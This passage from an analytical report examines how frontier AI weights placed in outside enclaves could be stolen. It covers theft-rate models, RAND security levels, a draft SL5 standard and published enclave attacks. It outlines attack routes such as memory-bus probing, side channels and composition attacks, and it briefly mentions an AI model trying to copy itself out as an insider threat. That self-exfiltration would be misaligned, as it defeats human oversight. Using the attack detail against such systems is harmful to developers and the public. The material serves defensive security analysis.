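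So far the effect is small. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained on the full material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 percent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent, so the open model became much better at hacking despite the cuts. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, which shows that one company's restraint achieves little when others do not share it.

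Governments may do more to lengthen the lag. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software vulnerabilities. The draft was open for public comment, and AsiaOne does not say how it would apply to published weights.

Leaving a skill out is also harder to reverse than training a model to refuse. A few dozen examples can remove a refusal, but restoring the missing hacking skills would take data and practice environments like those Moonshot took out. Moonshot's full version is therefore more useful to an attacker than the published one, so Moonshot has reason to keep the full version secret even though it gives away the other's weights.

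### A base for further training

A rival state might want stolen weights more as a starting point for further training than for use as they are. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can add to an existing model. Moonshot kept the Kimi K3 base and used far more computing power on the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The score on the hacking test rose from 33.3 to 81 percent. The score on Moonshot's own test of long coding projects rose less, from 55.95 to 61.2 percent.

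A state that did the same with stolen frontier weights would skip the expensive early stage of training, and its version could stay ahead of open models even after they caught up with the original. The simple model leaves this out because it assumes the stolen weights don't change.

How much the state gains from stolen weights depends on what it could have built itself. China's open models are only a few months behind the leading models, and its labs may have better unreleased ones, so stolen weights might save China a few months at most. A country with plenty of hardware but no leading lab would gain much more.

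### What limits a thief

A thief needs enough accelerators to hold the whole model. Kimi K3 has nearly three trillion weights, which take up about three terabytes at one byte each. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need 38 of them to hold a model of that size, or about 19 after rounding each weight to half a byte. Answering requests takes more memory.

Few countries have much suitable hardware of their own. Gomes cites 2024 research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had any that offered GPUs, the usual accelerators for AI. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent. But a thief can rent accelerators. The Firefox experiment shows that a serious attack can cost as little as $1,000 in computing, which a criminal group could easily afford.

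The cost of running a stolen model falls more slowly than the cost of getting the same performance from newer models. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. Part of that fall came from smaller models that did the same work, but a stolen model stays the same size. Hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year, which would roughly halve a thief's costs in two years. A thief with enough skill could save more by training a smaller model to imitate the stolen one, though the imitation would probably be less capable.

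Some thieves would keep the model to themselves. A state that stole the weights in an expensive operation loses its advantage if it publishes them, and it may also reveal how it got in. One secret user will usually do less harm than thousands of public ones, so h is smaller. But the victims will not know to prepare for attacks by a stronger model.

Finally, weights alone do not show how to make the next model. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open models and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so having the weights is not enough to repeat the training. Someone who stole Claude Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would have had an advantage for 64 days, until anyone could download an equally good model. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. A thief without a strong research team would have to steal again to keep up, and a repaired enclave might prevent that.

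## How irreversibility raises the protection required

Since one theft is enough to lose control of a model permanently, its developer needs to know how rare thefts must be. That depends on how many sites hold the model, how long it stays valuable and how much risk the developer accepts.

### Two ways to count the loss

Suppose attackers break an enclave b times a year, and each time they can use the secret inside for w days until its owner replaces it. If each day of access costs the owner v, then

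expected loss per year = b × w × v

Fast repair can make up for an enclave that breaks often. If an enclave breaks twice a year, each repair takes 60 days and each day until it is repaired costs $10,000, the owner loses $1.2 million a year. Repairing in 30 days halves the loss, and repairing in six days cuts it to $120,000.

Weights do not fit this formula, because a thief takes everything at once and keeps it after the repair. The developer should count thefts instead. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of successful thefts per year at one site. If thefts occur at random at that rate, the chance that one site gets through T years without any is exp(−λT). For n independent sites it is exp(−nλT), so the chance of at least one theft is

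P = 1 − exp(−nλT)

Suppose a developer places a model at ten sites, expects it to stay valuable for two years, and accepts at most a 5 percent chance of losing it. Then

1 − exp(−10 × λ × 2) ≤ 0.05

20λ ≤ −ln(0.95) ≈ 0.0513

λ ≤ 0.0026

That is about one theft per 390 site-years, where a site-year is one site operating for one year. These inputs are invented for illustration, and changing them would change the result a good deal.

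| Sites (n) | Valuable life (T) | Accepted risk (P) | Highest acceptable λ | One theft in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years | 5% | 0.0026 | 390 site-years |
| 1 | 2 years | 5% | 0.026 | 39 site-years |
| 50 | 2 years | 5% | 0.0005 | 1,950 site-years |
| 10 | 6 months | 5% | 0.010 | 97 site-years |
| 10 | 2 years | 1% | 0.0005 | 1,990 site-years |

A single model probably stays valuable for less than two years, since open models catch up within months on most measures. If it stayed valuable for only six months, the acceptable theft rate would be four times as high. But a developer that replaces its model every six months and sends each new one to the same ten sites always has a valuable model there. To keep the chance of losing any of the four models below 5 percent over two years, it still needs the original theft rate of 0.0026.

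The accepted risk of theft should depend on the harm it would do. If a theft would do $10 billion of damage, a 5 percent chance of theft means an expected loss of $500 million. For a model that could help someone cause mass deaths, a 5 percent chance would be far too high.

### When one break opens every site

The formula treats the sites as independent, which is doubtful when all ten run the same processor with the same firmware. A class break could open all of them at once. If class breaks lead to theft at a rate μ (mu) per year, the number of sites no longer matters:

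P = 1 − exp(−μT)

To keep the chance of theft over two years to 5 percent, μ must be at most about 0.026 per year, or one theft in about 39 years. This permits the same number of thefts as one per 390 site-years, because ten sites accumulate 390 site-years in 39 years. It may be harder to achieve, though, because the developer has to believe that nobody will use a flaw in the whole design for decades, and no enclave design in commercial use is anywhere near 39 years old.

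Real sites face both dangers, so the two rates have to share the same allowance:

P = 1 − exp(−(nλ + μ)T)

If the developer splits the allowance evenly, it can accept one class-break theft in 78 years and one separate theft in 780 site-years.

What a developer should do depends on which kind of break is more likely. Closing five of the ten sites halves the contribution from separate thefts but leaves μ unchanged. Better guards at a bank's data centre reduce λ there, but they do not stop someone from forging an attestation on a second-hand server elsewhere, which TEE.fail made possible.

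Using several enclave designs can make a leak more likely, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Engineers often mix suppliers so that one fault does not stop a whole service, but this also gives a thief more designs to attack. If a developer puts the same model in two designs instead of one, each with μ = 0.026, the chance of a leak over two years rises from 5 to nearly 10 percent.

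### Why published breaks do not give the theft rate

Researchers have published more than fifty attacks on enclaves since 2017, or over five a year. λ includes only thefts from working sites, and a published attack does not amount to one. If each did, no enclave would come close to a rate as low as one theft in 390 site-years.

Researchers usually attack their own machines, which they can open, restart and crash as often as they like. A thief at a guarded site may have to get past the staff, attach a device without anyone noticing, and take control of the host software. A thief who recovers a signing key from one processor still has to find the encrypted weights. Each attack also affects only certain processors, so any one server is vulnerable to only some of the attacks.

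Other considerations suggest a higher λ. The list leaves out flaws that states and criminal groups have found and kept secret, which a developer should fear most, and victims cannot report thefts they never noticed. The published count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on λ. But it shows that experts regularly find serious flaws in designs that the manufacturers had already checked, so a very low λ is hard to believe on the manufacturer's word alone.

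A record without thefts would not establish that λ is low either, unless it were very long. If N site-years pass without a theft, the record rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/N. Showing that λ is below 0.0026 this way would take nearly 1,200 site-years, or about 117 years at ten sites, and every theft would have to be detected. The AWS service that puts Claude in customers' buildings began only in December 2026. Developers therefore have to reason from the design and the attackers they expect, as RAND does in its security levels.

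### The irreversibility effect

In the 1970s, economists made a general case for extra caution about irreversible losses. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between preserving a virgin redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cutting, as the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) describes it in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. The authorities do not yet know how much each use is worth. If they preserve the forest now, they can still log it later, but logging it is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher argued that the expected benefits of logging should therefore be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails".

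Henry published on the same problem in the same year. In a text on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD credits the two papers with the idea of quasi-option value, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The tendency to hold back for this reason is called the irreversibility effect.

In an invented example, a developer can install its model in enclaves at outside sites now or wait a year. Each year of service earns $10 million. There is a 20 percent chance that the enclave design has a flaw that thieves will find in the first year, and a theft would cost $80 million. A year of testing by researchers will reveal whether the flaw exists.

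| Choice | If the design is sound (80%) | If it is flawed (20%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install weights now | +$20 million | −$60 million | +$4 million |
| Wait a year, then decide | +$10 million | 0 | +$8 million |
| Install a replaceable secret now | +$20 million | 0 | +$16 million |

Installing the weights now looks profitable, but waiting is worth twice as much because it lets the developer avoid the flawed design. The bottom row is for a replaceable secret, assuming a break costs $10 million and the owner then stops the service. If the design is flawed, the owner loses only its first-year earnings, so it has no reason to wait.

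The argument needs three conditions, which Sunstein quotes from later work by Fisher. The decision-maker must be uncertain about future costs and benefits, must expect to learn more with time, and must face at least one irreversible choice. A developer protecting frontier weights clearly meets the first and third. The second is less certain, and if waiting brings no useful information, quasi-option value is zero. Researchers keep testing enclaves, and a developer that waited from the summer of 2025 to the end of that year would have learned about TEE.fail. But manufacturers also keep replacing their designs, so by the time researchers understand one generation of processors, the developer may be choosing the next.

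The case for waiting is also weaker because a model, unlike a forest, may be worth less next year. If open models catch up in six months, waiting a year means never offering that model at outside sites. The case is stronger when choosing an enclave design for several successive models.

The early mathematical results apply most directly to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to log the forest, but a developer can also choose how many sites to supply. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it fails when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. A developer that urgently needs this year's revenue is in a similar position.

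### How far irreversibility alone can justify caution

Regulators who know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, as Sunstein argued in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He calls this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. A developer that keeps its weights at home for now is buying such an option and paying for it in lost business.

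Sunstein also explains that irreversibility is not enough by itself, and that the harm must be serious too. Every loss is irreversible in a sense, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but people don't take special precautions to prevent it. Likewise, a developer has no reason to demand a theft rate as low as one in 390 site-years for a model that anyone can match with a free download.

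He distinguishes two kinds of irreversible harm, the loss of future options and the loss of something that money cannot properly replace, such as a species. A developer's lost revenue belongs with the first kind, and the developer can reasonably put a price on it. Deaths caused by someone misusing a stolen model are closer to the second, and a dollar figure captures them poorly.

Either choice in a decision can cause irreversible losses. Sunstein's example is climate policy, where cutting fossil fuel use may increase reliance on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. A developer that refuses all outside access may permanently lose a customer to a competitor. More seriously, it may miss a dangerous fault that an outside evaluator would have found before release, and it cannot undo the harm that fault causes.

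### The developer's own data centre can leak too

No way of keeping weights is perfectly safe, since employees can steal them and intruders can break into the developer's network. An enclave should therefore be compared with the alternatives, and one that fails once in a century may be safer than an ordinary server in the developer's building.

This is right, but for most developers the outside sites come on top of the copy at home. If thefts from home occur at a rate λ₀, then

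P = 1 − exp(−(λ₀ + nλ)T)

Suppose λ₀ is 0.02 a year, which gives a 3.9 percent chance of theft over two years. Adding ten sites that each just meet the limit of 0.0026 raises it to 8.7 percent, so the outside sites more than double the risk. If the developer's own security is much worse, with λ₀ at 0.2, the chance is 33 percent without the ten sites and 36 percent with them. Such a developer should improve security at its own data centre before addressing the outside sites.

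The objection is strongest where enclaves replace weaker protection. An enclave at a cloud provider is plainly better than an ordinary server at the same provider. A developer can also use enclaves in its own data centre to limit what its administrators can read, which would lower λ₀.

### What it costs to refuse access

If the developer refuses to install its model at a bank that must keep its data in-house, the bank may run an open model instead, which the developer cannot monitor. Outside evaluators also lose access.

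When the risk is small, one extra site adds an expected harm of about λ × T × H, where H is the harm from a theft. If λ is 0.0026, T is two years and H is $10 billion, the expected harm is about $50 million. A site would justify the risk if its total value to everyone affected were greater than this, but many bank contracts would not be worth that much. The developer is a poor judge of whether the risk is justified, because it earns the fee while hospitals and other victims of misuse bear much of the harm.

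The same calculation gives a much lower risk for evaluations, because they are short. Suppose an evaluator needs the weights for two weeks at one site where λ is 0.026, ten times the limit above. The chance of a theft in that time is about 0.1 percent. A developer can therefore reject ten permanent installations and accept a brief evaluation without inconsistency.

The low figure holds only if the exposure ends after two weeks. If an encrypted copy of the weights stays behind, the exposure period T continues until the developer has destroyed every copy of its key. The rate during an evaluation may also be higher than the yearly average, because an unreleased model is the most valuable kind to steal and a thief who knows the dates can prepare.

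### Repair still protects weights that nobody has stolen

The formula for weights contains no repair time, which might suggest that repair is useless. It isn't, because faster repair lowers λ. Suppose new flaws open a site b times a year, each stays open for w years, and a thief who has an open site succeeds at a rate a per year. As long as the chances are small,

λ ≈ b × a × w

If one new flaw appears each year, a = 0.1 and each flaw takes 60 days to repair, λ is about 0.016, roughly six times the limit in the ten-site example. Repairing each flaw in about nine days would meet the limit. In this model, the risk to weights falls in proportion to repair time, as does the loss for replaceable secrets.

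Repairing an enclave cannot reduce the loss from stolen weights, so a developer with years of excellent repairs can still suffer the full loss from a single theft.

The exposure period w begins when a thief finds the flaw, but repair normally begins only once the manufacturer finds it too. If the thief finds it a year before anyone else, cutting the repair time from 60 days to zero shortens the exposure by only 14 percent. If the flaw is in the silicon and no update can fix it, w lasts until the operator retires the hardware or the developer stops sending models to it.

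### How AI attackers may change the rate

All these sums hold λ constant, although AI is quickly making attacks easier. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a much harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

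Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models came up with hypotheses and tested them, and they also made and fixed tools for themselves, which no model had done on the institute's earlier networks.

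Conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9 points out in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in separate tests, the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. It scored 52 percent on evasion tasks, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 percent. If that score reflects the model's ability to avoid detection, it matters at a guarded data centre, where a thief has to stay unnoticed.

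Still, the institute considers its results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, without human help, build working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Any reassurance from the missing safeguards is also temporary, because open models lag by only six to seven months in hacking, and attackers may be able to download something comparable by about June 2027.

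Zero Energy was a company network and had no enclave to break. The result applies mainly to the developer's administrator accounts and the program that serves the model, because AI can search both for weaknesses with little effort. AI helps less with attaching a device to a memory module, which still requires a person in the room.

AI can also find flaws in the mathematics that attestation depends on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, needed about 60 hours and $100,000 to halve HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸,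 making recovery about 67 million times easier. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that nobody had deployed HAWK and that its designers withdrew it the next day. If an enclave maker had already used it to sign attestations, a practical attack would have let thieves forge them on every machine of that design, which is a class break. A flaw in the cipher that encrypts the weights would be worse, because it would also open files copied years before. Anthropic's other attack, on the widely used cipher AES, poses no such threat because it works only on a version with seven of the usual ten rounds and needs an impossible amount of data.

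Defenders have the same tools. The AI Security Institute used frontier models to look for mistakes in its own cloud systems. It says this made the systems materially more resilient, and that the results were better where its staff put in more work. Enclave makers can do the same before they ship a processor, when they can still change the circuits. AI could therefore lower λ for future hardware while raising it for machines already in service.

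The ten-site example leaves little room for error in the meantime. Doubling λ from 0.0026 raises the chance of losing the model over two years from 5 to nearly 10 percent, and a tenfold increase in λ raises it to 40 percent.

Defenders may also struggle to keep up with what AI finds. Mythos Preview took a week to improve the attack on AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident the result was correct. An attacker can skip most of that checking and try the attack on a real machine. A manufacturer that receives more reports than its engineers can check will take longer to issue each repair, so w will grow while thieves become better at using the time.

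## Security levels proposed for frontier weights, and where commercial enclaves fall

A developer cannot measure a theft rate as low as one in 390 site-years before it deploys a model, so the published scales of protection are organised by type of attacker. The developer decides which attackers it needs to stop, then adopts the defences that experts think would stop them. On these scales, a commercial enclave is one part of strong protection but cannot provide it alone, mainly because manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

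### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to OC3.

| Attacker | Typical examples | Resources for one operation | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
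| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but more access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, help from a state | SL4 |
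| OC5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. The experts estimated how likely each method was to work for each kind of attacker against an ordinary technology company. RAND generally called for a defence against a method at the lowest security level where the attacker had more than about a 20 percent chance of success. It then adjusted the lists of defences with the experts, partly to add overlapping ones.

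Twenty percent is a high threshold for a loss that nobody can reverse, although "success" here means a useful step towards the weights, not the whole theft. RAND's definitions are also looser than the theft rates a developer might need, so reaching a security level does not show that a developer has met a particular limit on thefts. If each site faced one OC4 operation a year, a limit of one theft in 390 site-years would require defeating 389 of every 390 operations. RAND says only that an SL4 system can "likely thwart most standard operations" of this kind, and that the leading states can each run more than 100 such operations a year.

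The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offers its lists as a guide, not as a standard for certifying companies.

### What RAND asks of enclaves

RAND first asks for enclaves at SL4. At SL1, the developer encrypts its stored weights as best it can and relies on a cloud provider's guards. SL2 adds stronger encryption and a key management system. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and the developer keeps two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

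SL4 includes confidential computing "when available", on three conditions:

- The enclave protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the enclave and never leaves it.
- The enclave runs only audited, signed code, which outputs the model's responses and nothing else.

RAND noted in 2024 that the enclaves in AI accelerators did not meet the condition on physical attacks, and it considered the technology not yet ready for production. Its experts still overwhelmingly agreed that enclaves were the right next step. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) summarises this as a strong recommendation for models that need SL4 or SL5. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

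An enclave that met all three conditions would still not bring a system to SL4, which requires four independent layers of defence. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. Its experts gave the most capable OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribery at an ordinary technology company. An enclave does not help if the person who takes the bribe controls the key broker.

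For production use at SL5, RAND proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that runs the model internally and has no function for exporting the weights. No such device existed in 2024. RAND wanted the enclosure to meet "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but that standard has only four levels. RAND also doubted that meeting the standard would be enough and advised developers to consult national security agencies.

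### RAND's rules for other people's buildings

Some of RAND's less technical measures are harder to satisfy at a customer's site than the ones about enclaves. SL3 requires the developer or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to guard the data centre. The bank in the earlier example owns its building and employs the guards, so it would fail this requirement however good its enclave was.

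SL4 allows no third-party access to the weights or the protected area around them. Hardware in a cloud data centre needs at least its own room, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the SL4 requirements for storing weights. A bank would have to give up part of its building to people the developer trusts. AWS AI Factories partly meets this condition because Amazon operates the machines, but Amazon is also a third party, and the bank still controls the space around the machines.

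These measures are a benchmark, and a developer could try to match their protection in other ways. An enclave is the obvious candidate because it is designed to make security depend less on who owns the building. But it could replace guards only if it resisted someone who can open the server.

RAND has become more optimistic about SL5 since 2024, when it wrote that nobody could yet achieve it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that developers could start building now with proven technology. They would use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components work correctly. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, which leaves out most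 customers who want a model on their own premises.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers, governments and data centre companies. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and new chips.

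The draft uses RAND's OC5 attacker, which has about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Its main example target is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose best model is worth more for internal work than for sale. Thiergart and colleagues also treat an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but they leave defences specific to that threat to later versions.

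In the draft, a "Weight Enclave" is an isolated part of a network, inside a single building, that holds all the machines with direct access to the weights. It may contain thousands of processors. It has no direct network connection to Weight Enclaves elsewhere, and the larger network around it has no connection to the outside world. The term is easy to confuse with "processor enclave", but a developer could run processor enclaves on every machine in a data centre without having a Weight Enclave.

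Inside a Weight Enclave, Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerators to protect themselves even if an attacker controls the host computer or opens the hardware. This requires several features:

- **Identity.** Each accelerator has its own keys from manufacture and can attest to its own state without trusting the host.
- **Memory isolation.** The accelerator decides which parts of its memory the host may read. It must shut the host out before it decrypts anything, and encrypt the results before it lets the host back in.
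- **Encrypted links.** Accelerators encrypt everything they send to one another.
- **Tamper protection.** This covers the computing cores and the memory, where the weights are readable, as well as the part of the chip that stores keys. The chip may respond to tampering by erasing its data.
- **Code checks.** The accelerator runs only signed code, including the small programs that carry out each step of a computation.

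The last of these can be attacked even if the developer has signed every program. For example, one signed program might copy a block of memory and another might return a result to the host. Both are necessary and harmless in normal use, but a compromised host could run them in an unexpected order to send out the weights block by block. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack. They suggest that the accelerator could check the order of the steps, or that developers could merge many small programs into a few large ones and verify that those leak nothing.

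### What NVIDIA Blackwell lacks

Thiergart and colleagues identify gaps in Blackwell, the generation of NVIDIA accelerators after the H100. Blackwell relies on the processor's enclave to isolate its memory and verify its code, whereas under the draft, the accelerator would control both. The TEE.fail attack exploited this dependence.

NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks, and current accelerators have no defence against composition attacks. RAND had pointed out two years earlier that the H100 lacked physical protection, so a new generation of hardware did not fix the problem.

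Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that an accelerator can do without the processor's enclave. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks. But the draft warns that such features take years to develop and that developers must influence a chip while the manufacturer is still designing it. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

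The draft's other requirements would make it very difficult to place an SL5 model with an ordinary customer. The building would need shielding against radio emissions. Only people with the highest of five internal clearances could enter the protected area without an escort, and they would always have to enter in pairs. Because the network would have no outside connection, the bank could not link the model to its branches or its customers' phones.

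### Which attackers the manufacturers claim to stop

NVIDIA says in its *Trust & Threat Model* that its design should keep weights and keys from anyone with privileged access to the infrastructure, including host, storage and network administrators. The design protects against an administrator who reads the enclave's memory or attaches ordinary debugging tools, and against a thief who looks for unencrypted weights on a disk.

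NVIDIA then lists what the design does not cover:

- a malicious system image from the model provider;
- flaws in the inference program inside the enclave;
- an application that records users' data;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service;
- side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly through effects such as timing or patterns of memory access;
- physical attacks.

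The operator can also switch the machine off, since confidential computing does not guarantee that a service stays available.

Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP target much the same attackers, and both companies declared TEE.fail out of scope. Combining an Intel or AMD processor with an NVIDIA accelerator therefore does not add the missing protection against physical attacks, which all three manufacturers exclude.

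The exclusion of side channels gets less attention, but it concerns attackers who never touch the hardware. Unmitigated Risk describes TDXRay, a 2026 attack in which researchers reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a virtual machine protected by TDX. Language models first convert text into numbers by looking up pieces of words in a table. The host could see which parts of the table the program accessed, though it could not read the encrypted contents. TDXRay did not recover weights, but HyperTheft had already done so through a different side channel.

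### Placing commercial enclaves on the scale

RAND's levels apply to a whole system, so an enclave has no level of its own. The placements below are approximate and based on comparing RAND's categories with the attackers that NVIDIA includes and excludes.

| Attack on a model in a customer's data centre | Weakest attacker likely to manage it | Does NVIDIA claim to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an encrypted file and trying to read it | OC1 | Yes, while the key is safe |
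| Reading the enclave's memory as the host's administrator | OC3, as an insider | Yes |
| Exploiting a flaw in the inference program | OC2 or OC3 | No |
| Bribing whoever controls key release | OC3 | No |
| Watching memory access patterns from the host | OC3 or OC4 | No |
| Attaching a device to the memory connection | OC3, with access to the server | No |

The last row matters most for outside hosting. Even an OC1 attacker could afford the equipment for TEE.fail or DDRop. The skill required and the need to reach a server keep amateurs out. A company that owns the server already has access, and ten experienced professionals with several months and $1 million could plausibly acquire the skill, especially now that researchers have published the method.

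A commercial enclave therefore cannot be relied on, even at SL3, against an owner who is willing to open the machine. It does much better in a building guarded by someone trustworthy. The enclave stops the administrators, who are among the insiders SL3 is meant to stop, and guards and cameras make physical attacks harder. It could also serve as one of the four layers at SL4, though it would still fall short of RAND's condition on physical protection.

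The forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* calls enclave protection an important step for developers trying to reach SL5. It does help, since a thief would have to break the enclave as well as everything around it. But it is a small step against an attacker with a billion dollars, because enclave makers exclude attacks that cost a few hundred dollars from their threat models.

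### What tamper-resistance certificates cover

Two established certification schemes can be compared with RAND's scale. The first, FIPS 140-3, is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. Accredited laboratories test a module and assign it one of four levels.

| FIPS 140-3 level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
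| 2 | Visible evidence of tampering, such as broken seals |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, with erasure, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Hardware can meet the top level. Unmitigated Risk gives the example of the IBM 4758, a secure computer from the late 1990s that reached Level 4 of an earlier version of the standard. It erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures, and it could run any program inside. But it was a small, separate device, and a server full of accelerators is much harder to seal because it needs far more power and cooling.

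A certificate covers the module, not the systems that use its keys. A developer could use a certified Level 3 module as the key broker but release the weight-decryption key to an accelerator with no physical protection, where the weights would be readable. Thiergart and colleagues require Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, not for the accelerators.

They also require two of these devices in series, from different suppliers. This is safer than running one model on two different enclave designs, because a thief on the line has to break both devices.

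Common Criteria, an international scheme, comes closer to RAND's approach because it rates the attacker. Evaluators try to break a product and judge each attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. The product's rating, from "basic" to "high", shows how capable an attacker it resisted. Bank card chips often receive the "high" rating.

Even that rating does not amount to SL5, since an evaluation laboratory has a small team and a limited budget, while RAND's OC5 attacker has 1,000 people and several years. The manufacturer writes a document called the security target, which describes the threats the evaluation covers. A buyer has to read it, because a product can be certified against software attacks without covering physical ones.

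Probably no mainstream AI accelerator has a meaningful rating against physical attack for the parts that hold the weights. NVIDIA does not claim such resistance, and Thiergart and colleagues treat it as something that manufacturers still have to build. A certificate covering only the chip's key store would not change this, because the weights are in the accelerator's main memory.

### What developers have committed to

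Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, begins with recommendations for the whole industry. The policy has done so since version 3.0, which loosened the link between what Anthropic thinks is necessary and what it promises to do alone. Under the older policy, Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the required protections in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind.

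According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's recommendations to the industry include RAND's SL4. Anthropic also recommends that companies guard against insiders, including the chief executive. It still protects its own models at ASL-3, a level on its separate scale. It introduced this level in 2025, chiefly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. ASL-3 is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL4.

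The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tied security requirements to its own "High" and "Critical" ratings of dangerous abilities instead of using RAND's levels, which makes the requirements harder to compare.

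SL2 looks low for a model that is dangerous because of its hacking ability. RAND defines an SL2 system as one that stops individual professionals and opportunistic groups but not organised criminals, who would have an obvious use for such a model.

A promise about a developer's own data centre also means little unless it covers every place that holds the weights. RAND's lists apply to on-premises deployment as well as to training and research. Amazon says AWS meets Anthropic's security requirements for on-premises Claude, but this assurance is hard to place on RAND's scale because SL4, as RAND describes it, would be difficult to meet in a customer's building with commercial accelerators.

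### How far to trust an enclave

Ryan Hurst, who writes Unmitigated Risk and has deployed confidential computing, thinks most organisations are better off with it. An attacker who could once read a virtual machine's memory by taking over the hypervisor now has to use a side channel, a physical device or a broken root key, all of which are harder. Hurst considers this a significant improvement against curious administrators and ordinary software intrusions, but he calls it "a partial mitigation, not an absolute guarantee" against a well-resourced attacker with access to the hardware.

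Hurst traces the weaknesses to a change of purpose. Intel designed SGX for desktop computers, where a successful attacker would gain the key to one film. Cloud companies then used SGX and similar technology on shared machines, where the operator and other customers could be attackers and the contents are worth far more.

His favourable verdict concerns organisations in general, most of which protect data that no intelligence agency would spend $10 million to obtain. Frontier developers are in the minority he warns about. His test also compares using an enclave with running the same workload unprotected, so it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to send out the weights at all.

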